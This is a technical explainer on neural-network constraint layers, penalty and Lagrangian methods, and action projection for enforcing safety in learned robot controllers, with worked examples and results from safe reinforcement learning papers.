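# Neural network layers that enforce safety constraints on learned controllers and policies

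## What it means to constrain a learned controller

A constraint layer is the last stage of a neural network that controls a machine. If the command computed by the earlier layers would break a stated rule, the constraint layer replaces it with a permitted one. Engineers want such layers for robots, vehicles and cooling plants, where one bad command can wreck equipment or injure someone. The usual alternative is to penalize the network during training whenever it breaks the rule, then rely on what it has learned. A constraint layer enforces the rule regardless of what the network has learned, but only for some kinds of rule and only under assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

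Control theory describes a machine and its surroundings by a *state* x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. At each time step the controller chooses an *action* u, such as a motor torque. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, x′ = f(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance such as wind. A *policy* is a function that maps states to actions; in a learned controller it is usually a neural network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) frames the field's problem in these terms and adds that engineers may only partly know the dynamics, and even the constraints.

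In *reinforcement learning*, the network learns its policy by trial and error. Each action receives a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. This procedure does not enforce rules that the reward leaves out. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that can earn a high reward by driving fast, at a greater risk of collision.

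Most of what follows uses a simpler car, which drives straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v toward the wall, in metres per second. The action u is its acceleration toward the wall, which ranges from −2 m/s² (full braking) to +2 m/s². The controller picks a new u every tenth of a second. While the car is moving, its speed and distance after each step are v′ = v + 0.1u and d′ = d − 0.1v − 0.005u. Under full braking, the car needs v²/4 metres to stop, which is 25 metres from a speed of 10 m/s.

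### Four kinds of constraint

A programmer could try to express the instruction "Do not hit the wall" as any of four conditions. In the table, g is a function positive in forbidden states, c is a cost, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many runs.

| Limit on | Condition | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| the action | u lies in a fixed range | −2 ≤ u ≤ 2 |
| the next state | g(x′) ≤ 0 | still short of the wall in 0.1 s |
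| every future state | g(xₜ) ≤ 0 at all later times t | never reaches the wall |
| expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ B | crashes stay below a set average |

A limit on a controller's action, such as a vehicle's acceleration, does little to keep the vehicle from hitting a wall. The vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s² until it hits the wall without ever violating the limit.

The next-state limit accounts for the wall, but it takes effect far too late. At 10 m/s it rules out no action until the vehicle is 1.01 metres away, and from 0.99 metres no action can satisfy it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built an early safety layer on a condition of this type in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They conceded that the general problem might be intractable, because an action can have effects many steps later, and confined themselves to physical systems in which a correction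 over one or a few steps is enough. In their simulations they also set the minimum distance from obstacles slightly above zero, to leave room for inertia. A small margin works for slow or nimble machines, but the vehicle here would need 25 metres at 10 m/s and 100 metres at 20 m/s.

The wall instruction really belongs to the limit on every future state. Zhao, He and colleagues class collision avoidance this way, along with a robot that may let go of a glass only once the glass is on a stable surface: one violation is irreversible, and a good average does not undo it. The difficulty is that some states are still legal but already lost. At 20 metres and 10 m/s the vehicle has touched nothing, yet even under full braking it hits the wall 2.8 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. The controller therefore has to keep the vehicle inside a smaller region, the states with d ≥ v²/4, from which braking can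 still save it. Such a region is a *control-invariant set*: from each state in it, some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system in the set forever. (Control barrier functions are one way to describe these sets and to stay inside them.)

Once the designer knows the set, the constraint on the future becomes a constraint on the present action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines the *safe action set* of a state as the actions after which some policy can still meet the constraint at all later times. For the vehicle at 10 m/s, every action is safe at 27.02 metres or more. At 26 metres, the safe actions run from −2 to 0, so the vehicle may coast but not speed up. At 25 metres, only full braking is safe, and at any shorter distance no action is safe.

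This dependence on the state and the dynamics makes state constraints difficult. The formula v²/4 came from school physics and a known braking force, but most machines have no such formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard numerical method, finds the largest control-invariant set by working backward from the forbidden states over a grid. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A walking robot has dozens of these variables, compared with the vehicle's two.

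Reinforcement learning researchers most often constrain a policy by limiting its expected total cost, which is the defining feature of a *constrained Markov decision process*. This approach is popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms need little change. Many of them use Lagrangian methods, which turn the limit into a penalty of adjustable weight. Suppose that a crash costs 1 and ends the run, that everything else costs nothing, and that the budget B is 0.01. Without discounting, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the limit. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) stress in *Safe Score Matching* that the expectation averages over starting states as well as over runs, so even the best policy under such a limit can break the constraint in individual cases. If one start in a hundred puts the vehicle at high speed, a compliant policy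 may crash every time from there. Discounting loosens the limit further, since late crashes then count for less than early ones.

Limiting an average cost is closer to enforcing a rule at every step in theory than in practice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations and use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so an undiscounted cap on expected visits also caps that probability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that setting the budget to the lowest possible cost, usually zero, turns the limit on the average into a strict prohibition. In practice, however, a learning algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of runs and can miss rare failures. A policy that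 crashes in one of every thousand runs on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a thousand test runs without a crash.

### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint is *hard* if the controller's construction guarantees it for every setting of the network's weights, given stated assumptions. It is *soft* if training only rewards compliance or penalizes violation, so that the policy complies only as well as it has learned to. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes an intermediate level, in which constraints hold with a stated probability.

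Authors also call a constraint hard when they mean only that the task allows no exceptions. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a soft constraint, which limits the number of crashes per run, from a hard one, which forbids a robot from ever hitting a pedestrian. Stating such a requirement does not guarantee that the controller will meet it. Li and colleagues start from a condition that must hold at every step, but they use a network trained on data to estimate which actions meet it. They therefore call the constraint hard "at the level of the formulation" and measure the finished policy's safety by experiment.

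The simplest constraint that is hard by construction takes one line of code. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the last layer of the network computes some number z and the controller applies u = 2 tanh(z), the vehicle's command lies between −2 and 2 for every state and every choice of weights, including random ones. For a general range the formula is

u = ½(u_max − u_min) tanh(z) + ½(u_max + u_min).

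*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, bounds its actions with tanh, and *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) applies a scaled version to every algorithm it compares. This guarantees that actions stay within the permitted range, but it offers almost no protection against hitting the wall. The guarantee is easy to provide because the range is the same in every state and does not depend on the dynamics. Brunke and colleagues observe that constraints on inputs are typically hard in practice, whereas constraints on states may be soft.

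Even this trivial layer affects learning. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(4) about 0.999, large values of z all give nearly the same action, so the random variation that a learner uses to explore has almost no effect when z is large. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) limits z before applying tanh for this reason. Cutting actions off at the bounds instead can be worse. In *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, doing so with one type of policy produced so many actions exactly on the bounds that training often failed.

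Hard constraints are more useful when they can vary with the input. The network in *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) satisfies any list of linear inequalities on its output, and the coefficients may change with the input. The proof covers all inputs but assumes that at least one output satisfies the whole list. That assumption is false for the vehicle at 20 metres and 10 m/s, so no architecture can satisfy the constraints there. Penalties applied in training don't need this assumption, but they generally cannot guarantee compliance in use, particularly on inputs unlike the training data (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026, *HardNet++*).

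The choice between hard and soft constraints depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car collision, but warns that they require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. It describes soft constraints as adequate in simulation, for preferences, and for recoverable violations such as a slight overshoot in speed.

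### Convex sets, projections and quadratic programs

Most constraint layers rest on three ideas from geometry and optimization. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a set as *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips passes outside it. The points that satisfy a linear inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary. The points that satisfy several linear inequalities at once form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces that is always convex.

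*Projection* replaces a point outside a set with the nearest point in the set and leaves points already in the set unchanged. If the set is convex and includes its boundary, there is exactly one nearest point. If the set is a crescent, two of its points may be equally near to a point in its hollow. For the vehicle at 26 metres and 10 m/s, the permitted accelerations run from −2 to 0, so projection changes a proposed acceleration of 1.5 to 0 and leaves a proposed −1 as it is. Unlike projection, the tanh layer alters values that were already permitted. For example, it turns a z of 1 into an action of 1.52.

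Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex safe action set so that the corrected action is unique. They call the assumption mild because designers commonly build a convex region inside the true safe set. The layer then also forbids the safe actions outside that region, and it can forbid many of them when the true set is in separate pieces. In an example from Li and colleagues, a simulated quadrotor can pass a group of obstacles on the left or on the right. An action halfway between two good ones may lead straight into the obstacles, in which case no convex safe region can contain both good actions.

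A *quadratic program* minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. To correct an action, a layer can solve

minimize ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to Gu ≤ h,

where u_prop is the action that the network proposes, and the matrix G and vector h encode the constraints for the present state. The quadratic function is a round bowl whose lowest point lies at the proposed action. Each constraint is a straight wall that closes off part of the bowl, and the solution is the lowest point still accessible. When the proposed action is itself accessible, the layer returns it unchanged.

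### Three claims about safety

The claim that a controller "guarantees safety" may mean that its output satisfies the coded constraint, that the system stays in the coded safe set, or that nothing harmful happens. Each meaning requires more evidence than the one before.

A mathematician can prove, without seeing the vehicle, that the output satisfies the coded constraint, because this is a fact about a computation. The proof holds only if the safe action set is not empty and the software solves the correction problem correctly.

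Whether the vehicle stays in the coded safe set also depends on the road, the brakes and the sensors. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² where the code assumes 2. At 25 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the layer commands full braking, as the constraint requires. A tenth of a second later the vehicle is outside the safe set, where no action satisfies the constraint, and it hits the wall at 5 m/s despite braking fully the whole way. An error in the measured distance could also cause a collision on a dry road. Brunke and colleagues, like much of the field, assume direct access to possibly noisy measurements of the state and set aside the problem of estimating it. They also state that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that the formal problem contains.

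A controller can satisfy all its constraints and still cause harm. On a dry road with perfect sensors, the vehicle stops short of the wall and never leaves its safe set, but it may still run over a pedestrian standing in between, because its state includes the distance to the wall and nothing about people. Schoellig and colleagues explicitly define safety as satisfying constraints over time, which makes it possible to prove theorems about it. The designer still has to judge which constraints matter in the world, and a proof about the network cannot show that the designer chose the right ones.

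## Penalties and cost limits that a policy learns to respect

Training can discourage safety violations in three main ways. The designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, let the training algorithm adjust the size of the penalty, or restrict each change to the network's weights so that the estimated cost stays within a limit. All three methods act only on the weights, so the finished controller can still output any action in its range.

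### A fixed penalty

The simplest method replaces the reward r with r − wc, where c is the cost of a violation and w is a weight that the designer picks before training. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximizes the new reward. The result depends on w and on the shape of the penalty, which can be seen in the problem of maximizing u subject to u ≤ 1, where the correct answer is u = 1.

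With a quadratic penalty, the learner maximizes u − w(u − 1)² in the region above 1. The slope there is 1 − 2w(u − 1), which reaches zero at

u = 1 + 1/(2w).

This gives 1.1 at w = 5 and 1.01 at w = 50. No finite weight removes the violation, because the penalty is almost flat just past the limit while the reward still increases at a rate of 1.

With a linear penalty, w(u − 1), the penalized reward has a slope of 1 − w above the limit. If w is greater than 1, going past the limit loses more than it gains, so the maximum is at u = 1. If w is less than 1, the learner still gains by raising u, so it pushes u as high as it can. The designer therefore needs to know how fast the reward grows with the violation, which is easy here but very hard for a walking robot. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training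 which weight will produce a desired level of safety. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated very high constraint costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Even with a large enough weight, a trained network misses the exact optimum. During training, the policy explores by varying its actions at random. Suppose that u varies around a mean with a fixed spread. Raising the mean slightly increases the reward by the same amount but, whenever u is above 1, adds a penalty w times as large. Gain and loss balance when w · P(u > 1) = 1, so the best mean leaves a violation probability of 1/w, which is 20% at w = 5 and 1% at w = 100. An engineer can switch off the random variation after training, but the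 network's own errors remain. They differ from state to state, and if training can only shift them all together, the same calculation applies to them. Training also adds error because it stops after a finite number of steps and estimates every slope from a sample of runs.

### A penalty that training adjusts

Lagrangian methods search for the weight during training. The designer sets a budget B for the expected cost, and a *Lagrange multiplier* λ takes the place of w. After each batch of runs, the algorithm estimates the policy's average cost J, adjusts the network to raise reward minus λ times cost, and then updates the multiplier:

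λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − B)),

where α is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy is over budget and shrinks while it is under. PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that learns from fresh runs and limits how far each update moves the policy. SAC-Lagrangian combines it with Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses stored experience. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes PPO-Lagrangian as the more stable but the hungrier for data, and notes that SAC-Lagrangian has biased value estimates and no formal safety guarantee.

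In theory, the multiplier produces a policy that meets the budget once training has converged, but Achiam and colleagues stress that the policies along the way have no such assurance. The one-line problem shows why. Let u range from −2 to 2, treat u as the cost with a budget of 1, and suppose that the learner always finds the best u for the current λ. It picks 2 when λ is below 1 and −2 when λ is above 1. Each choice of 2 raises λ by α and each choice of −2 lowers it by 3α, so u settles into the cycle 2, 2, 2, −2. The average cost is exactly 1, but three of every four policies exceed the budget.

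Neural networks show a less regular version of this cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced it to the multiplier responding only to accumulated past excess. They added terms for the present excess and its rate of change, as in a PID controller. Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, keeps the multiplier and brings back the quadratic penalty. In the one-line problem this gives u = 1 + (1 − λ)/(2w), so u changes smoothly with λ and equals 1 when λ = 1.

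Lagrangian methods work poorly with a budget of zero, which would in theory forbid every violation. Costs are never negative, so with B = 0 the multiplier can only rise or stay the same. Researchers using Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks introduced by Ray and colleagues, have commonly allowed a cost of 25 per run. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit to 0 and found that training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods never reached a reasonable reward.

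### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy close to the budget during training. From runs of the current policy, CPO estimates how a small change Δθ in the network's weights would affect the reward (the gradient g) and the cost (the gradient b). It then solves

maximize gᵀΔθ subject to J + bᵀΔθ ≤ B and ½ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ.

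The matrix H measures how much a change in the weights alters the policy's choice of actions, and δ caps that effect. CPO then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy both limits. If no step that δ allows meets the budget, CPO takes one aimed only at lowering the cost. Like a constraint layer, CPO solves an optimization problem, but it does so once per training update to choose weights, whereas a layer does so at every time step to choose an action.

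In theory, the expected cost after an exact update is at most

B + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400ε. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07. The bound also assumes that averages are computed exactly. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that in practice CPO oscillates around the limit and exceeds it badly, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint affects the update only near the limit.

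Experiments comparing CPO with Lagrangian methods have had mixed results. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held the cost closer to its limit than an adjustable multiplier did. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods.

### Violations that a cost limit lets through

A limit on the average cost does not limit the cost of individual runs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals. Under CPO, the average cost per run was 16.75, but one run in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. A Lagrangian method with the thermostat-style correction had a lower average cost than an unconstrained learner, 13.72 compared with 19.88, but its worst one run in a hundred had a cost of at least 83, compared with 68 for the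 unconstrained learner.

The average can also hide states in which the policy regularly fails, so some researchers train a second network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network worsens the oscillation and can penalize safe regions near hazards. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to steady training. The multipliers still come from data, so the constraint remains soft. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies from all these methods may perform well in tests and still fail catastrophically in use.

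A learner with no prior knowledge also has to break a constraint to discover it. If two worlds differ only in whether one action causes damage, the learner receives the same data in both, and so behaves the same way, until it tries that action. It therefore either never tries the action, even in the world where it is harmless and useful, or eventually causes damage in the other. If only a crash has a cost for the vehicle approaching a wall, every estimate of J is zero until the first crash. Until then, a multiplier that starts at zero stays there, and training proceeds as if there were no wall.

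In its 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, OpenAI set the goal of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. The car would need to learn about accidents from another source, such as a simulator, recordings or a model of the dynamics.

### What soft methods do without

Soft methods require much less from the designer than a constraint layer, which must compute the permitted actions and therefore needs a model of how actions change the state. Soft methods can be trained with only a record of what happened and a signal that marks violations. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) favoured a Lagrangian method partly because it makes no restrictive assumptions about the dynamics and can learn from raw camera images.

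The cost can be anything that a program can detect in a recording. One cost in SafeVLA applies when a robot hits an object it saw earlier but can no longer see. Another applies when the robot makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table. Either rule seems hard to write as an inequality in the robot's current position and speed.

Reinforcement learning also accounts for delayed consequences without separately calculating the states from which failure is unavoidable. If the vehicle coasts past the 25-metre mark at 10 m/s, it hits the wall 25 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the algorithm still gives that crash 78% of its full weight when evaluating the decision to coast.

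Finally, a soft method adds no computation after training. The robot runs the same network as before, with no solver that could be slow or fail to find an answer.

### Robots that follow written instructions

These advantages matter most for *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Zhang and colleagues further trained such a model in simulated homes, using a library of 150,000 scenes. They defined five hazards, including tight corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment, and assigned a cost of 1 to each violation. They set the cost limit at 20% of the level the same model had converged to when trained for the task alone. They then trained the model with a Lagrangian version of PPO for 15 to 25 million steps.

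The table gives the share of successful runs and the average cost per run.

| Training | Find an object | Pick it up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the summed cost of the three tasks by 83.58% compared with training on the task reward alone, and success rose slightly. The fixed penalty lowered success on two tasks and did not improve safety on the third. SafeVLA also kept cost low in scenes built to make the task nearly impossible, averaging 2.2 against 71.7 for the model trained on the task alone.

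When finding an object, SafeVLA still broke a rule nearly twice in an average run, as one would expect from a soft constraint, but this was within the budget of about 2.3 per run. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, the cost rose to 3.1, over the budget. Training in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards gave a cost of 5.0, which supports the point that a learner has to meet dangers to learn to avoid them.

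*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy by trial and error inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained this network and a collision predictor on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions. The policy then practised in the predicted video, while a multiplier pushed its predicted risk below a budget of 0.2. With obstacles near the target object, it completed 53.25% of runs without a collision, against 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles in places it had not trained on, it completed 49.62%, against 49.50% for SafeVLA. On a real robot arm, it completed 70% of runs safely across five tasks. Its predicted risk in one test was 0.101, within the budget, but that figure averages only the 16 riskiest steps of an imagined run. The paper states that it does not establish that the deployed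 robot meets the original cost limit.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to the multiplier itself, because it penalizes cost throughout training and so makes the policy too cautious even where there is no danger. They train a second network, a *critic*, to estimate the worst safety margin that lies ahead. If ℓ is the present margin, positive when the robot is safe, the critic learns to satisfy

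Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, Q′),

where Q′ is its estimate at the next step. The minimum carries the worst moment forward, whereas an expected cost would let many safe moments dilute it. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training pursues only the reward, and elsewhere it pursues only safety. Across five benchmarks this lowered the cost by between 21% and 74% compared with SafeVLA. On a simulated wheeled robot, 54% of runs reached the goal without a violation, but only 33% did when the researchers used the same critic as an ordinary penalty. The best figure on any benchmark was 68%. Because the critic learns from limited data and from another model's judgments of images, Tayal and Nambi report safety only as an experimental result.

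*VLSA* (2025) argues for adding a constraint layer at run time instead, because retraining takes substantial resources and leaves safety a soft objective. *SafeDojo* reports a 28.5% safe completion rate with that layer in tests with obstacles near the target. The layer also needs precise geometry and a calibrated camera. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) finds that even the strongest vision-language-action models often complete tasks unsafely. More capable models were generally safer, so the paper recommends improving perception and control rather than relying on filters alone.

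## Correcting an action by projecting it onto the safe set

At every time step, a projection layer takes the action that the network proposes and outputs the nearest permitted one, whereas a penalty acts on the policy's weights. "Nearest" usually refers to straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with each action treated as a point whose coordinates are the individual commands. If the constraints are linear, finding this point means solving a quadratic program, or just evaluating a short formula if there is only one constraint.

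### One linear constraint

Suppose that an action u is permitted if g·u ≤ C. Here g has one entry for each component of the action, and g·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each entry measures how strongly that component pushes the constrained quantity toward its limit. The layer has to minimize ½‖u − u_prop‖² under this constraint. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint and forms

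L = ½‖u − u_prop‖² + λ(g·u − C).

Because the problem is convex, u is the solution exactly when some λ satisfies four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

- u = u_prop − λg, so any correction runs along g, at right angles to the boundary.
- g·u ≤ C, so the output is permitted.
- λ ≥ 0, so the constraint can only push the action back toward the permitted side.
- λ(g·u − C) = 0, so the constraint pushes only if the output lies on the boundary.

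If the proposal is already permitted, λ = 0 meets all four conditions and the action stays as it was. Otherwise λ must be positive, so the output lies on the boundary and g·u = C. Substituting the first condition gives g·u_prop − λ‖g‖² = C. One formula covers both cases:

λ = max(0, (g·u_prop − C)/‖g‖²), u = u_prop − λg.

If g = (3, 4), C = 2 and the proposed action is (1, 1), then g·u_prop is 7, which exceeds the limit by 5. Dividing 5 by ‖g‖² = 25 gives a multiplier of 0.2, so the output is (1, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.4, 0.2). This action meets the limit exactly, since 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2. The correction moves the action by a distance of 1. Lowering only the second component, to give (1, −0.25), would also satisfy the constraint but would move the action by 1.25.

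The length of the correction is the excess divided by ‖g‖, so it grows when the action has little influence on the constrained quantity. If g were a hundred times shorter and the excess were still 5, the correction would have a length of 100, probably far beyond what the motors can produce. If g is zero, the action has no effect on the constrained quantity and the formula divides by zero. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) applies the formula to every torque that its policy samples and describes the projection as always feasible. That is true only if g is nonzero and the motors have no torque limits, since each limit adds a constraint.

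### A layer with a learned constraint

The formula needs g, and for many machines nobody has written it down. Dalal and colleagues learned it from data. They assumed that sensors measure a *safety signal* c, such as the temperature in a data centre, which has to stay below a limit C. A small network takes the state x and outputs g(x), which predicts the signal after the next action:

c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u.

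The prediction is linear in the action, though it can depend on the state in a complicated way, so the limit on the next state becomes g(x)·u ≤ C − c(x) and the projection formula applies. With several signals, the layer computes a multiplier for each one and makes only the correction with the largest multiplier, all in three lines of code.

Training the predictor requires only records of a state, an action and the next state. The engineer does not need to know what policy produced them, which is useful when the records come from human operators or old control software. Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending at a time limit or a violation, and a network with ten hidden units was enough. Varied data mattered more than a low prediction error. When each episode repeated a single random action, the network fitted its data more accurately, but the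 layer performed worse.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a jumping target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that has to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the spaceship's bow touches a wall. The ball's region and the corridor are each 1 unit wide, and the layer's limits left a margin of 0.1 in the ball tasks and 0.05 in the spaceship tasks.

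The baseline was reward shaping, which applies a fixed penalty for coming close to a boundary. The researchers tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and trained with 10 random seeds for each width and task. A substantial share of episodes ended in a violation at every width, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern.

With the safety layer, no evaluation episode during training ended in a violation on any task, for any of the 10 seeds. The policies also learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target, since the others kept hitting walls before they could earn the reward. The comparison favours the layer somewhat, because it started with a model fitted to 1,000 random episodes that the reward-shaping policies did not have. Those episodes could also end in violations, which the count of zero leaves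 out.

Dalal and colleagues observed zero violations but did not prove that violations cannot occur. They proved that their formula solves the linearized problem if it has a solution at which at most one constraint is active, meaning that it has a positive multiplier. The proof does not bound the error in g(x). If the predicted signal were never wrong by more than ε, lowering the limit to C − ε would guarantee that the next state respects the original limit, but the paper derives no such ε. The hard constraint is therefore the learned inequality, and whether the ball stays in its box depends on the margins and on how well that inequality matches the simulator.

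Later tests found many violations where the match was poorer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the layer on six tasks with five seeds each in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022). After training, the share of unsafe steps ranged from 2.59% in a driving task to 18.79% for a quadrotor following a circular path, compared with 3.81% and 48.40% for a learner without constraints. They attribute the failures to errors in the linear model and to correcting only one step ahead. Their safety signal was 1 in an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so unlike a distance to a wall, it gave no warning as danger approached. In Zhao, Sun and colleagues' *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, the linear model worked well for a drone and a three-joint arm. Safety violations rose sharply on a four-legged robot with eight motors, whose response to its actions is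 far from linear.

### Two constraints at once

Dalal and colleagues defended the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time by noting that a robot usually has only one nearest obstacle. Corners, where two constraints are active at once, caused no trouble in their tests. But the assumption can fail in a simple case. Suppose the action (u₁, u₂) must satisfy u₁ ≤ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, and the network proposes (1, 0.5). The nearest safe action is (0, 0), where both constraints are active.

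The first constraint has g = (1, 0) and an excess of 1, so its multiplier is 1. The second has g = (1, 1) and an excess of 1.5, so its multiplier is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The formula uses the first multiplier, which is larger, and returns (0, 0.5). That action breaks the second constraint, since 0 + 0.5 is greater than 0. The true projection is (0, 0), where both constraints are active. Correcting for each constraint in turn gives (0, 0.5) and then (−0.25, 0.25), which satisfies both constraints but is farther from the proposal than (0, 0).

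The proposition also needs a stronger assumption than the one it states. Its proof assumes that the proposal satisfies every constraint that is inactive at the solution. That assumption fails, for example, when the constraints are u₁ ≤ 0 and 0.1u₁ ≤ 0.05 and the proposal is u₁ = 1. The proposal violates both constraints, but only the first is active at the solution, u₁ = 0, because the second only requires u₁ ≤ 0.5. The formula gives the constraints multipliers of 1 and 5, so it picks the second and returns 0.5, which violates the first. Dividing each constraint by the length of its g removes this error, because the formula then picks the boundary farthest from the proposal. The error probably made little difference in the original experiments, where all the constraints in a task were distances in the same units.

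Dalal and colleagues suggested two ways to handle several constraints. One merges them into a single signal, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls, and worked about equally well in a rough test on their simplest task. The other tries every combination of constraints that might be active.

### Checking whether a shortcut is exact

A controller can use a fast formula safely if it can tell when the answer is wrong. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, provides such a test. His shortcut takes all the constraints that the proposal breaks and finds the smallest change that puts the action exactly on all their boundaries. If the rows of the matrix A_V hold the g of each broken constraint, and r_V lists the excesses, then

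λ_V = (A_V A_Vᵀ)⁻¹ r_V, u_V = u_prop − A_Vᵀ λ_V.

When the proposal breaks only one constraint, this is the earlier formula. Goel proves that if the rows of A_V are linearly independent, then u_V is the true projection if and only if u_V satisfies every constraint, including those the proposal already met, and no entry of λ_V is negative.

For the proposal (1, 0.5), both multipliers are 0.5 and the output is (0, 0), so the certificate confirms the answer.

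| Constraints | Proposal | Largest multiplier only | All broken constraints | True projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ ≤ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0 | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5), forbidden | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| u₁ ≤ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0 | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0), permitted but not nearest | (0, −0.5) |
| u₁ ≤ 0, u₂ ≤ u₁ | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5), forbidden | (0, 0.5), forbidden | (0, 0) |

In the second row, the multipliers are 1.5 and −0.5. The negative value means that the second constraint is pulling the action toward its boundary instead of leaving it free to stay inside. In the third row, the proposal breaks only the first constraint, but correcting it breaks the second. This failure is more serious because it makes the action forbidden, while a negative multiplier alone reduces performance somewhat.

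When the certificate fails, Goel's fallback tries small sets of constraints one after another, treating each set as active and applying the same two checks. No set needs to contain more constraints than the action has components, so the search is finite. With 20 constraints, there are 211 sets to try for a two-component action. For a seven-component action there are 137,980, so a general quadratic-program solver is a more practical fallback. Both fallbacks require that a permitted action exists.

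In Goel's simulation, a point mass steered around two circular obstacles. During part of the run, the shortcut gave a permitted action with a negative multiplier, and the search took over. The combined method agreed with a standard solver to within a ten-millionth and averaged 17 microseconds per step, compared with 658 for the solver. Its slowest step was only 5.3 times faster than the solver's slowest, and this worst-case comparison is more relevant for a controller with a fixed deadline.

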